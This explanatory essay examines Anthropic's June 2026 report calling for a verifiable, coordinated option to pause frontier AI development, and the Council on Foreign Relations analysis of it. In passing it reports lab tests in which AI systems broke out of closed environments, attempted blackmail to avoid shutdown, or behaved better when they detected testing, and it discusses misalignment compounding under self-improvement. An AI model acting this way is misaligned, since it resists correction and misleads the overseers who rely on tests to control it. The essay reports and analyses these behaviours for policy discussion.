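# Anthropic's June 2026 call for AI arms control

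## Who made the call, and what do its terms mean?

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, published a report titled *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI. They thought the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced development, if each developer could verify that the others had stopped. On 18 June the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, published Gordon M. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), an analysis of the report. In the opening line, Goldstein describes Anthropic as urging its rivals to pursue "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control".

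### The people and organisations

Anthropic is based in San Francisco and was about five years old when the report came out. Its AI model, Claude, began as a chatbot that answered questions and drafted text. Newer versions also work as agents, which means a user sets a goal and the model works on it for hours, writing and running code and using other software. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that it had filed confidentially to go public days before the June report. Warnings about AI are a large part of how the company presents itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said Anthropic had built a brand on being the responsible frontier lab. In the industry, "frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them.

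The report came from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. Anthropic formed it from three of its research teams: one that stress-tests models to find their limits, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic justifies the institute by saying it can see things that only the builders of frontier systems can see, and can tell the public about them. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic for much of the data in the June report.

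Clark leads the Institute. He is a co-founder of Anthropic and its Head of Public Benefit. According to his profile at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, he was a technology journalist and then policy director of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He still writes a newsletter, Import AI, which has more than 100,000 readers. On the day the report came out, he told Axios that the company wanted the report to "socialize the concept" and reach lawmakers before they started hearing about it in earnest from elsewhere (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

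Favaro's background is less usual for an AI company. According to an earlier profile by the European Leadership Network, she held posts at King's College London, the University of Hamburg's institute for peace research, the think tank BASIC, and RAND Europe, and worked on how emerging technologies affect arms control. So one of the two authors who compared training runs with missile silos in the June report had studied arms control agreements professionally.

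CFR is an independent membership organisation, think tank and publisher that takes no institutional positions on policy, so the analysis of 18 June is Goldstein's own view. He is an adjunct senior fellow at CFR who works on emerging technology and international security, a former managing director of the technology investment firm Silver Lake, and the author of a book on McGeorge Bundy and the Vietnam War. Two months earlier, he had written about Anthropic in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, which predicted that efforts to contain the spread of advanced AI would probably fail, so he already doubted that containment was possible when he came to the June report.

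### Two models in the spring of 2026

The Mythos in that title is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company attributed to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. It allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

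Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair such flaws before attackers found them. By 2 June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the programme.

On 9 June, five days after publishing its case for an option to pause, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. The timing looks odd, and it matters for later arguments about the company's motives. Mythos Preview stayed restricted. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and has some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted. Those safeguards are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy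 the model's abilities, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The launch was in line with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had adequate safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in those safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

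On 12 June, soon after the wide release, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to both new models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic suspended access and later restored it. Goldstein was writing in the week after that order, when news coverage of the company was as much about national security as about business.

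### How a company builds a frontier model

A model like Claude consists largely of a huge collection of numbers called weights. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century English Romantic poetry to recognise a new poem in that style and write one of its own, though no programmer gave it rules for doing so.

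A training run is the computation that turns data into a model. The first stage uses the most computation, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a second stage, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. The processing power for all this is called compute, and it is a large part of why building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, so a building full of chips may be training a new model or serving an existing one.

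Anthropic divides the work people do around a training run into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea to try. For example, finding the faulty setting that keeps crashing a training run is engineering, but deciding whether the run was worth the chips is research. Much of the June report's argument depends on this distinction, because Favaro and Clark held that Claude had become very good at carrying out tasks that someone else had defined but still lagged well behind people in judging which tasks were worth doing.

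### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement would occur if a model took over both kinds of work. The June report defines it as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Clark told Axios he thought it more likely than not that, by the end of 2028, someone could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so.

Recursive self-improvement would work roughly as follows. A model proposes changes to the way its developers train models like itself. It writes the code, tests the changes on small models, keeps whatever works and starts a full training run. This produces a second model that is better at AI research than the first, and the second model repeats the process. The process is recursive because each round produces the model that does the work in the next. Human engineers who use Claude to write code faster are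 not yet in this loop, because they still decide what the code is for. Anthropic said that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and did not regard it as inevitable.

The idea of self-improving AI dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. *RSI Is the New AGI* briefly traces this history. People often call this rapid advance an "intelligence explosion", but self-improvement wouldn't necessarily cause one. A system could design its successor and still have to wait months for the chips to train it. In the June report's scenario for self-improving AI, the pace of development depends on how much compute is available and how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to use it. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group that criticized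 the June report, has published work disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour and cannot directly choose the goal behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to reach a place, but nobody could have known this from its behaviour until the coin moved. In another case, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them it was right without making it right more often.

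Neither of these failures did any harm. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either impossible or extremely difficult. For that to happen, a system would need to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have the opportunity, for example through broad access to cloud computing. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

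Recursive self-improvement adds a way for small faults to build up. If the coin-collecting agent had trained and tested its own successor, it might well have left the coin where it always was, and the successor would have passed. The June report raises the same kind of worry, that the rare misalignments of current models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of ...". Anthropic also described the opposite possibility, in which well-aligned models find solutions to the problem that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they cannot. Anthropic said it was least certain about this part of the future, and its case for having the option to pause depends heavily on that uncertainty. A pause would stop frontier development for a time, and a slowdown would reduce its speed. Either would give alignment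 research a chance to catch up.

### Arms control

NATO defines arms control as "mutually agreed upon restraints or controls", usually between states, on the development, production, stockpiling, spread, deployment and use of weapons and troops. It does not have to involve disarmament or a treaty. A teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium counts both unilateral, non-binding political commitments and negotiated agreements among many countries as forms of arms control.

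Suppose two countries agree on a limit of 100 missiles of a certain type for each side. Each gives the other a declaration, which lists how many it has and where they are. Inspectors visit the listed sites, and satellites watch the rest of each country, to check the declarations. The agreement also needs some response to a breach, because otherwise inspectors who found an extra missile could only report it. The other country might first demand an explanation and, if it doesn't get a good one, withdraw and start building missiles again.

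Verification means establishing, to a standard the other parties accept, that a party is keeping its word. The June report separates it from a lower standard, detectability, which is whether anyone can notice the forbidden activity. In the missile case, a satellite photograph of a new silo is enough for detection, but verification takes much more, because it has to satisfy the other parties that a country has no more than 100 missiles anywhere, including places it never listed. Anthropic thought even detectability would be much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies.

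The parties would also be different. NATO's phrase "usually between states" fits missiles because governments own them. But private companies build most frontier models, and the June report describes labs in several countries agreeing to stop under the same conditions. Companies can make promises and sign contracts with one another, but they cannot conclude a treaty, so any agreement binding under international law would need their governments.

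### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had made an earlier prominent call for a pause in an open letter published on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance, but the labs did not stop.

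That letter asked every lab to stop at once, without waiting for the others to agree or for anyone to build a means of checking. It is often called the unconditional proposal, in contrast to the June report, and this is mostly fair. But the signatories did want the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The letter did not explain how to verify a pause. Three years later, Favaro and Clark treated verification as the first problem to solve, and made Anthropic's own willingness to stop depend on solving it.

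## What exactly did Anthropic ask for?

Anthropic asked for the means to pause frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to pause. The request takes up the last five paragraphs of the June report, under the heading "What should we do?", after a long account of code, experiments and staff surveys. Those paragraphs contain a judgement about the world, a goal, a forecast of the company's own behaviour and a promise. Readers who did not distinguish between these reached very different conclusions about what Anthropic wanted.

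### The wording

Favaro and Clark began by saying that if it were possible to slow AI development effectively, to gain time to deal with its consequences, doing so "would likely be a good thing". But they warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Someone could therefore agree with them and still oppose any particular slowdown because they thought it wouldn't be effective.

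Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and "societal structures" could keep up with the technology. This goal is broader than preventing a loss of control. Even if every model were perfectly aligned, a country might want time to adjust to the models' effects on its labour market. Clark told the BBC, in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), that people might one day choose to collect the benefits for biology and medicine and pause AI research while they absorbed the changes to society. In that scenario, people would keep using existing models while developers stopped building more capable ones.

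Anthropic wrote that if verification systems existed, and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed or stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The word "expect" makes this a forecast rather than a promise, just as a company that expects to open a factory next year breaks no promise if it doesn't. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* described the sentence as a halfhearted commitment, which seems fair.

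Anthropic promised that its institute would do research, with many others, and help build the systems a credible pause would need. Those systems would have to let each developer confirm that the others had slowed or stopped, and prevent anyone from using a coordinated slowdown to get ahead in secret. The company also promised to organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the following months, and to publish what came out of them. These promises are the only part of the request that outsiders could hold Anthropic to without anyone else acting first.

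### The conditions and the gaps

Favaro and Clark thought a slowdown or pause would be meaningful only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, took part. The labs would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, presumed that Anthropic had OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in mind. All four are American companies, so a deal among them alone would fail the condition about countries. An agreement would also fail these conditions if it let one lab finish a training run while the others stopped at once, or if each lab reported on itself and nobody could check.

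It is less clear how many labs would be enough. "Multiple" could mean three labs or all of them, and Favaro and Clark did not explain whether a single holdout would release Anthropic from its expectation. The conditions also don't match the worry behind them, which was that the least cautious developers would catch up. Those developers must be behind the leaders, but the conditions cover only labs at or near the frontier, and Favaro and Clark did not say how far behind a lab can be and still count as near.

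The paper acknowledged other gaps. It said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it specified none of these.

Clark did give an example of a trigger in a 17 June interview for Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken out of closed environments or attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Clark said the world would need the option to slow or pause if the rate of such behaviour rose a hundredfold every time Anthropic trained a new system. He added that the company had not encountered anything like that, so his example gave no reason to pause in June.

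A trigger like this works for misalignment because labs can run the same tests on each new model and count the results. A trigger for societal structures would be much harder to write. For instance, unemployment might rise sharply after a new model came out, but it can rise for many reasons, and the labs would surely argue about the cause.

Ending a pause would be just as contentious. If a hundredfold rise in misbehaviour had triggered it, people could disagree about whether to end it once the rate fell or only once researchers understood why it had risen. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, so a lower rate might be misleading. Favaro and Clark did not say whether a government, an international body or a panel appointed by the labs should decide. They also did not say how long a pause should last, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for at least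 six months. Scientific American asked Anthropic how such a brake would work while preparing its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, but got no reply.

### Why Anthropic would not stop alone

Anthropic could have stopped its own frontier work without waiting for any of this. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but they thought it would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation they believed was missing. Taken with their warning about the least cautious developers, this amounts to arguing that a careless lab may take the lead if a careful one stops.

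The company had taken this position before. Nolan notes that in February it dropped a pledge to train new systems only if it could be sure beforehand that its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The argument's strength depends on how close the competitors are and whether they really are less careful. On Odd Lots, Clark put China six to twelve months behind, and leaned towards twelve. If he was right, a six-month pause by every American lab would use up between half and all of their lead. That is a real drawback, at least for anyone who wants the American labs to stay ahead. But the argument is weaker against a pause of a few weeks, or against an offer to stop first for a short time if others then followed. Favaro and Clark compared a pause by one lab with a verified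 pause by many, and did not discuss anything in between.

### The three futures behind the request

Just before the request, the authors described three ways that AI development might go.

In one scenario, progress that has looked exponential flattens out, perhaps because more compute and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark would still expect major changes, since most organisations have barely begun to use existing models, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. They included this scenario for completeness but thought it unlikely, because nothing they could measure had yet levelled off. It would give governments the most time to adapt, so it provides the weakest case for a pause.

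In another scenario, efficiency gains compound. AI systems do most of the work of developing AI, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. Anthropic thought the world was probably heading for this.

The authors expected bottlenecks to hold such companies back, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose writing code takes 80% of a project's time, and Claude does it ten times as fast. The project then takes 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if Claude wrote the code instantly, the project could go at most five times as fast, because the other 20% of the work would take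 as long as before. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because Claude was producing so much code that human review of it had become a bottleneck.

The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement, in which people mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark thought people might fail to build the tools to tell whether alignment was getting better or worse. If so, a government that waited for clear evidence of danger before starting work on a brake might never get that evidence. This is probably the best reason in the June report for starting early.

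The request does not depend on any one of these futures. Compounding gains alone could justify giving institutions more time. The danger of losing control comes mainly with full recursive self-improvement, which was also meant to be the main subject of the promised conversations. Anthropic was therefore asking for a precaution against something that had not happened yet. Clark made the same distinction on Odd Lots, saying that compounding returns inside AI companies were clearly under way but that no AI system had yet built itself autonomously. A later estimate by the evaluation group METR is consistent with this. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by about as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, with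 substantial uncertainty.

### Was it a call for a pause?

Many headlines said Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. Agence France-Presse ran the title *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, but the story by Pigman (2026) said the company had only suggested one. CNN's headline said Anthropic was calling for a "global freeze", but Isidore (2026) wrote in the article, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, that companies should consider slowing or pausing. Fortune's headline said the company was urging a global pause, and Nolan's article then added the conditions. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also described the report as calling on the major labs to slow down or temporarily stop.

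Other outlets were closer to the text. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026), stated the main point, and Quartz reported that Anthropic had called for a coordinated mechanism but not an immediate unilateral pause. Gizmodo noticed how heavily Anthropic had hedged, but opened its article by saying that the company was urging a "unilateral slowdown", which Favaro and Clark had argued against.

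Anthropic soon corrected the headlines. A spokesperson told Business Insider (*Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*, 2026) that the firm wanted its leading competitors to have systems that would allow a pause, but was not calling for one.

Campaigners who want AI development to stop disagreed about whether to welcome the report. In PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the report "a cry for help" and urged governments to negotiate a treaty. But ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, argued in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that its language was deliberately vague, offered something to both investors and people worried about AI, and committed the company to nothing concrete. Anthropic was clear, however, that it was working towards recursive self-improvement.

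ControlAI's evidence included an interview Clark gave to Anderson Cooper on CNN the evening the report came out. Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow or pause. ControlAI quoted the start of the answer, where Clark said the company had built powerful technology and would keep building it. But Clark went on to compare AI development to a car, saying "all I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal". Surely, he said, "at some point in the future we might want that option". He imagined companies easing off the gas and concentrating on getting the scientific advances they already had out into the world.

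ControlAI also said that Clark sidestepped the danger of losing control when Cooper brought up science fiction films in which machines kill their makers. Clark did talk about whether people could verify and trust AI systems, which he compared to thousands of new colleagues arriving in a newsroom. But he finished by asking how anyone would keep control of "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before, as Isidore also reported. So ControlAI quoted him selectively. The full interview still supports ControlAI's main claim, because Clark spoke of a brake people might want later and never said anyone should use one now.

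The car comparison is a little misleading, because Anthropic already has a brake. It can stop training new models whenever it likes, but it has no way to make sure that other developers are doing the same.

People who replied to ControlAI online made two main points. One was that the report did contain a commitment, to hold conversations and publish the results, though this was far weaker than a commitment to pause. The other was that wanting an option to pause is a clear position. People who expect AI to go well with sensible precautions can want the option as one of those precautions and still think that stopping today would be a terrible waste, while people who expect a catastrophe will find the option inadequate but should still prefer having it. If campaigners accept support for the option only from people who also want an immediate pause, they will lose those who expect AI to go well.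 One reply conceded that by the time the signs of danger are clear, it may be too late for a pause to work.

ControlAI and Anthropic's spokesperson are right that the text did not call for a pause, despite the headlines saying it did. The charge of deliberate vagueness is less convincing. Favaro and Clark were fairly precise about what a pause would require and open about what they had not worked out. They were vaguest about Anthropic's own part, which depends on the meaning of the word "expect". Goldstein's phrase, a "regime" of arms control, is closer to the text than "pause", because Anthropic was asking for shared rules and a way to check that they were followed.

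By September, Anthropic was using firmer language. In June it had said the option would be good for the world to have. In a September blog post, reported by Nolan (2026), it wrote that everyone would be better off if AI companies set up a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as they could.

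## How did the Council on Foreign Relations analysis read it, and is the reading accurate?

Goldstein read the June report as a call for arms control and thought Anthropic was right to make it. He also thought the company had understated both the dangers of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. His central reading fits the text fairly well, but several of the facts he used to support it do not.

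### The argument

Goldstein first argues that Anthropic's models are increasingly central to US national security, citing four recent episodes. In April the company held back Mythos Preview. In June it reportedly had half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency, working on offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department then issued its order on foreign users. The government invoked export controls for that order, according to CFR's president, Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The fourth episode is the June report itself, which Goldstein considers arguably the most important. If one part of a government restricts a company's product and another part uses it against adversaries, it is natural to think about the product in terms of arms control.

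He then cites Anthropic's figures on how much code its engineers produce and how much of it Claude writes, a 52-fold gain in speed, and a doubling every four months in the length of tasks that models can complete. He takes these as signs that recursive self-improvement is approaching, and describes four dangers.

Goldstein warns that attackers could use a self-improving system to design new biological and chemical weapons, or cyber weapons that break into military command networks. He says self-improvement could also fatally weaken human oversight, and quotes Anthropic's warning that misalignment could compound. The time needed to develop a new model would shrink from months to seconds, and AI systems might communicate with each other in ways people cannot follow, because they would keep rewriting their own algorithms. Goldstein notes that Anthropic does not discuss the new weapons, the speed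 or the opaque communication.

Next he asks why the race can't slow down, and credits Anthropic with acknowledging four obstacles. Earlier verification regimes took decades to build. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Checks would have to cover everyone in the race. Someone would have to control the supply of chips. He adds China as a fifth obstacle, because he thinks a global pause is out of reach without Beijing, which is unlikely to cooperate.

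Goldstein concludes that the effort may be imperative, though it will be difficult. Industry leaders can wait, or they can try to act collectively despite steep odds. He prefers that they try, though he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

### Who proposed arms control?

"Urging its rivals" is Goldstein's wording. Favaro and Clark named no rival and asked no company to do anything, though they said they would invite other AI companies to talk. But his reading was common, as the headlines about the report had shown.

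The June report uses the word "regimes", but only for past agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Scientific American called this a loose model and said Anthropic gave few specifics. Goldstein wrote that the company was proposing "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", which is too generous, because Anthropic had only listed what such a process would need to achieve.

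The term "arms control" is fair, because Favaro and Clark themselves called the task an "arms control problem". Clark also told CNN, as Isidore reported, that rival countries had found ways to stabilise parts of the nuclear arms race during the Cold War, and that AI might need something similar.

Goldstein had already suggested "a new paradigm of arms control driven by AI companies" in an April 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. He argued that Washington was years away from agreeing on rules and that AI companies would have to act first. He proposed a "coalition of the willing" led by companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would agree on shared principles, reporting requirements, testing protocols and security practices, and would have to engage the makers of open models, which outsiders can modify. The companies would also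 pay for a joint research centre on AI security and protect it from commercial interference, including attempts to withhold proprietary data. He wanted them to recruit people who had spent years working on chemical and biological proliferation. He called all this a long shot.

So in June he credited Anthropic with something close to his own April proposal. But companies in the April coalition would adopt common safety standards and keep developing AI, whereas Favaro and Clark wanted an option to stop. The four companies he named are also all American, so the coalition would not meet the June report's condition about countries.

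It's also doubtful that companies should lead. Clark told BBC Newsnight that the world would eventually need new regulations, in a story republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The day before the June report, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. Goldstein's picture of a deadlocked Washington was soon out of date. His own June article opens with an order that cut foreign users off from two frontier models. An access ban is far from a set of safety rules, but the government clearly did not need years to act.

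### The figures

Anthropic reported, as Goldstein says, that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and that task lengths were doubling roughly every four months. But he left out the company's caveat that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Goldstein misdescribed the 52-fold figure, writing that by April Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. In Anthropic's test, Claude rewrites some code that trains a small AI model, and the score is how much faster that code then runs, not how much faster Claude runs.

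The comparison over time is also wrong, because the 52 is measured against the code Claude was given at the start of the test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the May 2025 model's score at 2.9, so the score improved about eighteenfold over eleven months. That improvement is on only one test, and Anthropic warned in a footnote against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

Goldstein then used this supposed speed to explain why Claude writes so much of the company's code. But Favaro and Clark's explanation was that Claude had begun to run code itself and to work for longer without help. A much faster chatbot would probably not have had the same effect if engineers still had to copy and paste its answers.

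His description of Mythos Preview has a similar problem. He wrote that the model "self-created the most powerful cyber weapon in history", a stronger version of a line from his *Six Reasons* article. Anthropic had not set out to train the model in hacking, but *Six Reasons* itself describes how the company's engineers asked Mythos to find flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. "Self-created" could easily make a reader think the model had decided to build a weapon.

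### Where the two years came from

Goldstein wrote that Anthropic had warned of a breakthrough "perhaps two years away". The June report gives no such date. Its timeline of AI development at Anthropic marks the point where Claude might build and train its successors as "20XX?". The furthest dated forecast in the text is for 2027, when AI systems might manage tasks that take a person weeks.

The figure probably came from Clark, though Goldstein gives no source. On the day the report came out, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) attributed to Clark the view that some models could be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years. A month earlier, Clark had written in his newsletter that there was about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for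 2027. He thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two.

In June 2026, the end of 2028 was two and a half years away, so "perhaps two years" is a reasonable rounding of one person's forecast, but a less reasonable summary of the company's report. Clark's 60% also leaves a 40% chance that automated AI research takes longer. He wrote that this would reveal some fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI that people would have to fix.

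Goldstein also changed the forecast from Clark's estimate of when a model could train its successor to a date for a breakthrough that could produce a model able to evade human control entirely. A lab might well build a model that can train its successor without producing one that can evade control, for instance if its researchers could still test each successor and refuse to run the ones that failed.

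### Would development become instantaneous?

Goldstein's least defensible claim is that the time needed for innovation would fall from months to "literally seconds" and that Anthropic had not discussed the matter. Favaro and Clark discussed the pace of self-improvement at some length. They expected it to depend on compute and efficiency gains inside the lab, while clinical trials, elections and other human processes outside it would still be slow.

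Goldstein reasons that an AI system could continuously rewrite its own code. It could certainly edit a program in seconds, but a new frontier model needs new weights, which take weeks or months to train. The system would also need chips to test its ideas before using them in a full training run.

Researchers who take very fast self-improvement seriously still discuss it on a timescale of months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power. It examined two obstacles that would slow progress: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation might take months to train. Forethought's later *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reached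 a similar conclusion about shortages of training data.

It is still unclear how much limited compute would slow AI progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily a lab can substitute thinking for computing power. If substitution is easy, a million AI researchers could keep making progress on the same chips, but if it's hard, most of them would be waiting for compute. The study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and its two economic models produced different results. So Goldstein could fairly have said that Anthropic's bottlenecks might turn out to be weaker than the company expected.

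The speed also matters for the danger to oversight. Clark illustrated how errors might compound with an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate each time a model builds a successor. If nobody corrects the errors along the way, accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. If each generation takes three months, 50 generations take more than twelve years, and people have a chance to notice that something is going wrong. If each takes a second, all 500 take less than ten minutes.

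Goldstein was right that the June report does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI systems communicating in an opaque language. The first omission is weak evidence that Anthropic overlooks these weapons, because his own April article quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions". The June report also covers other kinds of misuse, including mass surveillance and individually tailored propaganda.

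Goldstein offered no evidence for his claim about opaque communication. He first wrote that self-improvement "may" allow it, but in his conclusion he described it as something self-improving models do.

### The obstacles

Goldstein's quotations make arms control sound harder than Favaro and Clark made it sound. They introduced the missile treaty by saying that none of this was "necessarily impossible in principle", and he left those words out. He also quoted them as saying that "this arms control problem is much more challenging than with other technologies", but they wrote that about the *detectability* part of the problem. This cut distorts their point only somewhat, because nobody can verify compliance without some way to detect cheating. It still extends the claim to matters such as choosing who judges a dispute, which may be no harder for AI than for missiles.

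The obstacle about chips is Goldstein's own, though he presented it as one Anthropic had acknowledged. As evidence, he quoted Anthropic's sentence that the pace of progress "becomes determined entirely by the availability of compute". That sentence is about a scenario of full recursive self-improvement, not about enforcing a pause. He also left out the parenthesis that comes next, about finding more efficient methods, which weakens his argument because a lab that found such methods could keep improving its models on the chips it already had.

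Still, it's a good argument for monitoring the chip supply, regardless of who made it first. It also contradicts his claim about speed, because monitoring new chips would do little to stop AI systems that could develop successors in seconds.

He also overstated the growth in total AI computing capacity, writing that it had grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses almost the same words but gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, which is an increase of 230%. By October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year.

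Goldstein named Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the market leaders, but Epoch AI put Nvidia at over 60% of total compute, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Google builds frontier models and can supply itself with chips of its own design, so a scheme that monitored only Goldstein's three companies would miss it.

He was right about China. The word "China" does not appear in the June report, and Favaro and Clark mentioned geopolitical pressures only in passing. This is a serious gap in a proposal that depends on labs in several countries.

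His complaint that Anthropic understated the barriers is therefore stronger than his complaint that it understated the risks. Anthropic had no plan for chips or China, but it had discussed one of the three dangers he accused it of ignoring, and he had no evidence for another.

The corrections strengthen Goldstein's conclusion. Verification regimes took decades to build, so there is a case for starting early even if self-improvement turns out to be gradual. If a successor takes months to train on a huge number of chips, inspectors have something to look for and time to find it. If Goldstein were right that development would take seconds, an agreement to pause could hardly work once self-improvement began, because a lab could break it and finish before inspectors arrived.

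## How strong is the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development?

Favaro and Clark's case for an option to pause starts from the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development. They supported this claim with eight main measurements. The evaluation group METR made one, and Anthropic made the other seven on its own staff and models, using Claude as the judge for two of them.

### How long a task can a model finish?

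METR gives models a large set of tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, but it can't necessarily work for 12 hours itself.

Favaro and Clark wrote that progress was accelerating, with the horizon's doubling time down from seven months to roughly four, but their three examples show growth slowing a little in the second year. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled about 4.5 times in the first year, or once every 2.7 months, and three times in the second, or once every four months. The examples are a poor illustration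 of acceleration, but three models are too few to overturn METR's trend, which draws on many more.

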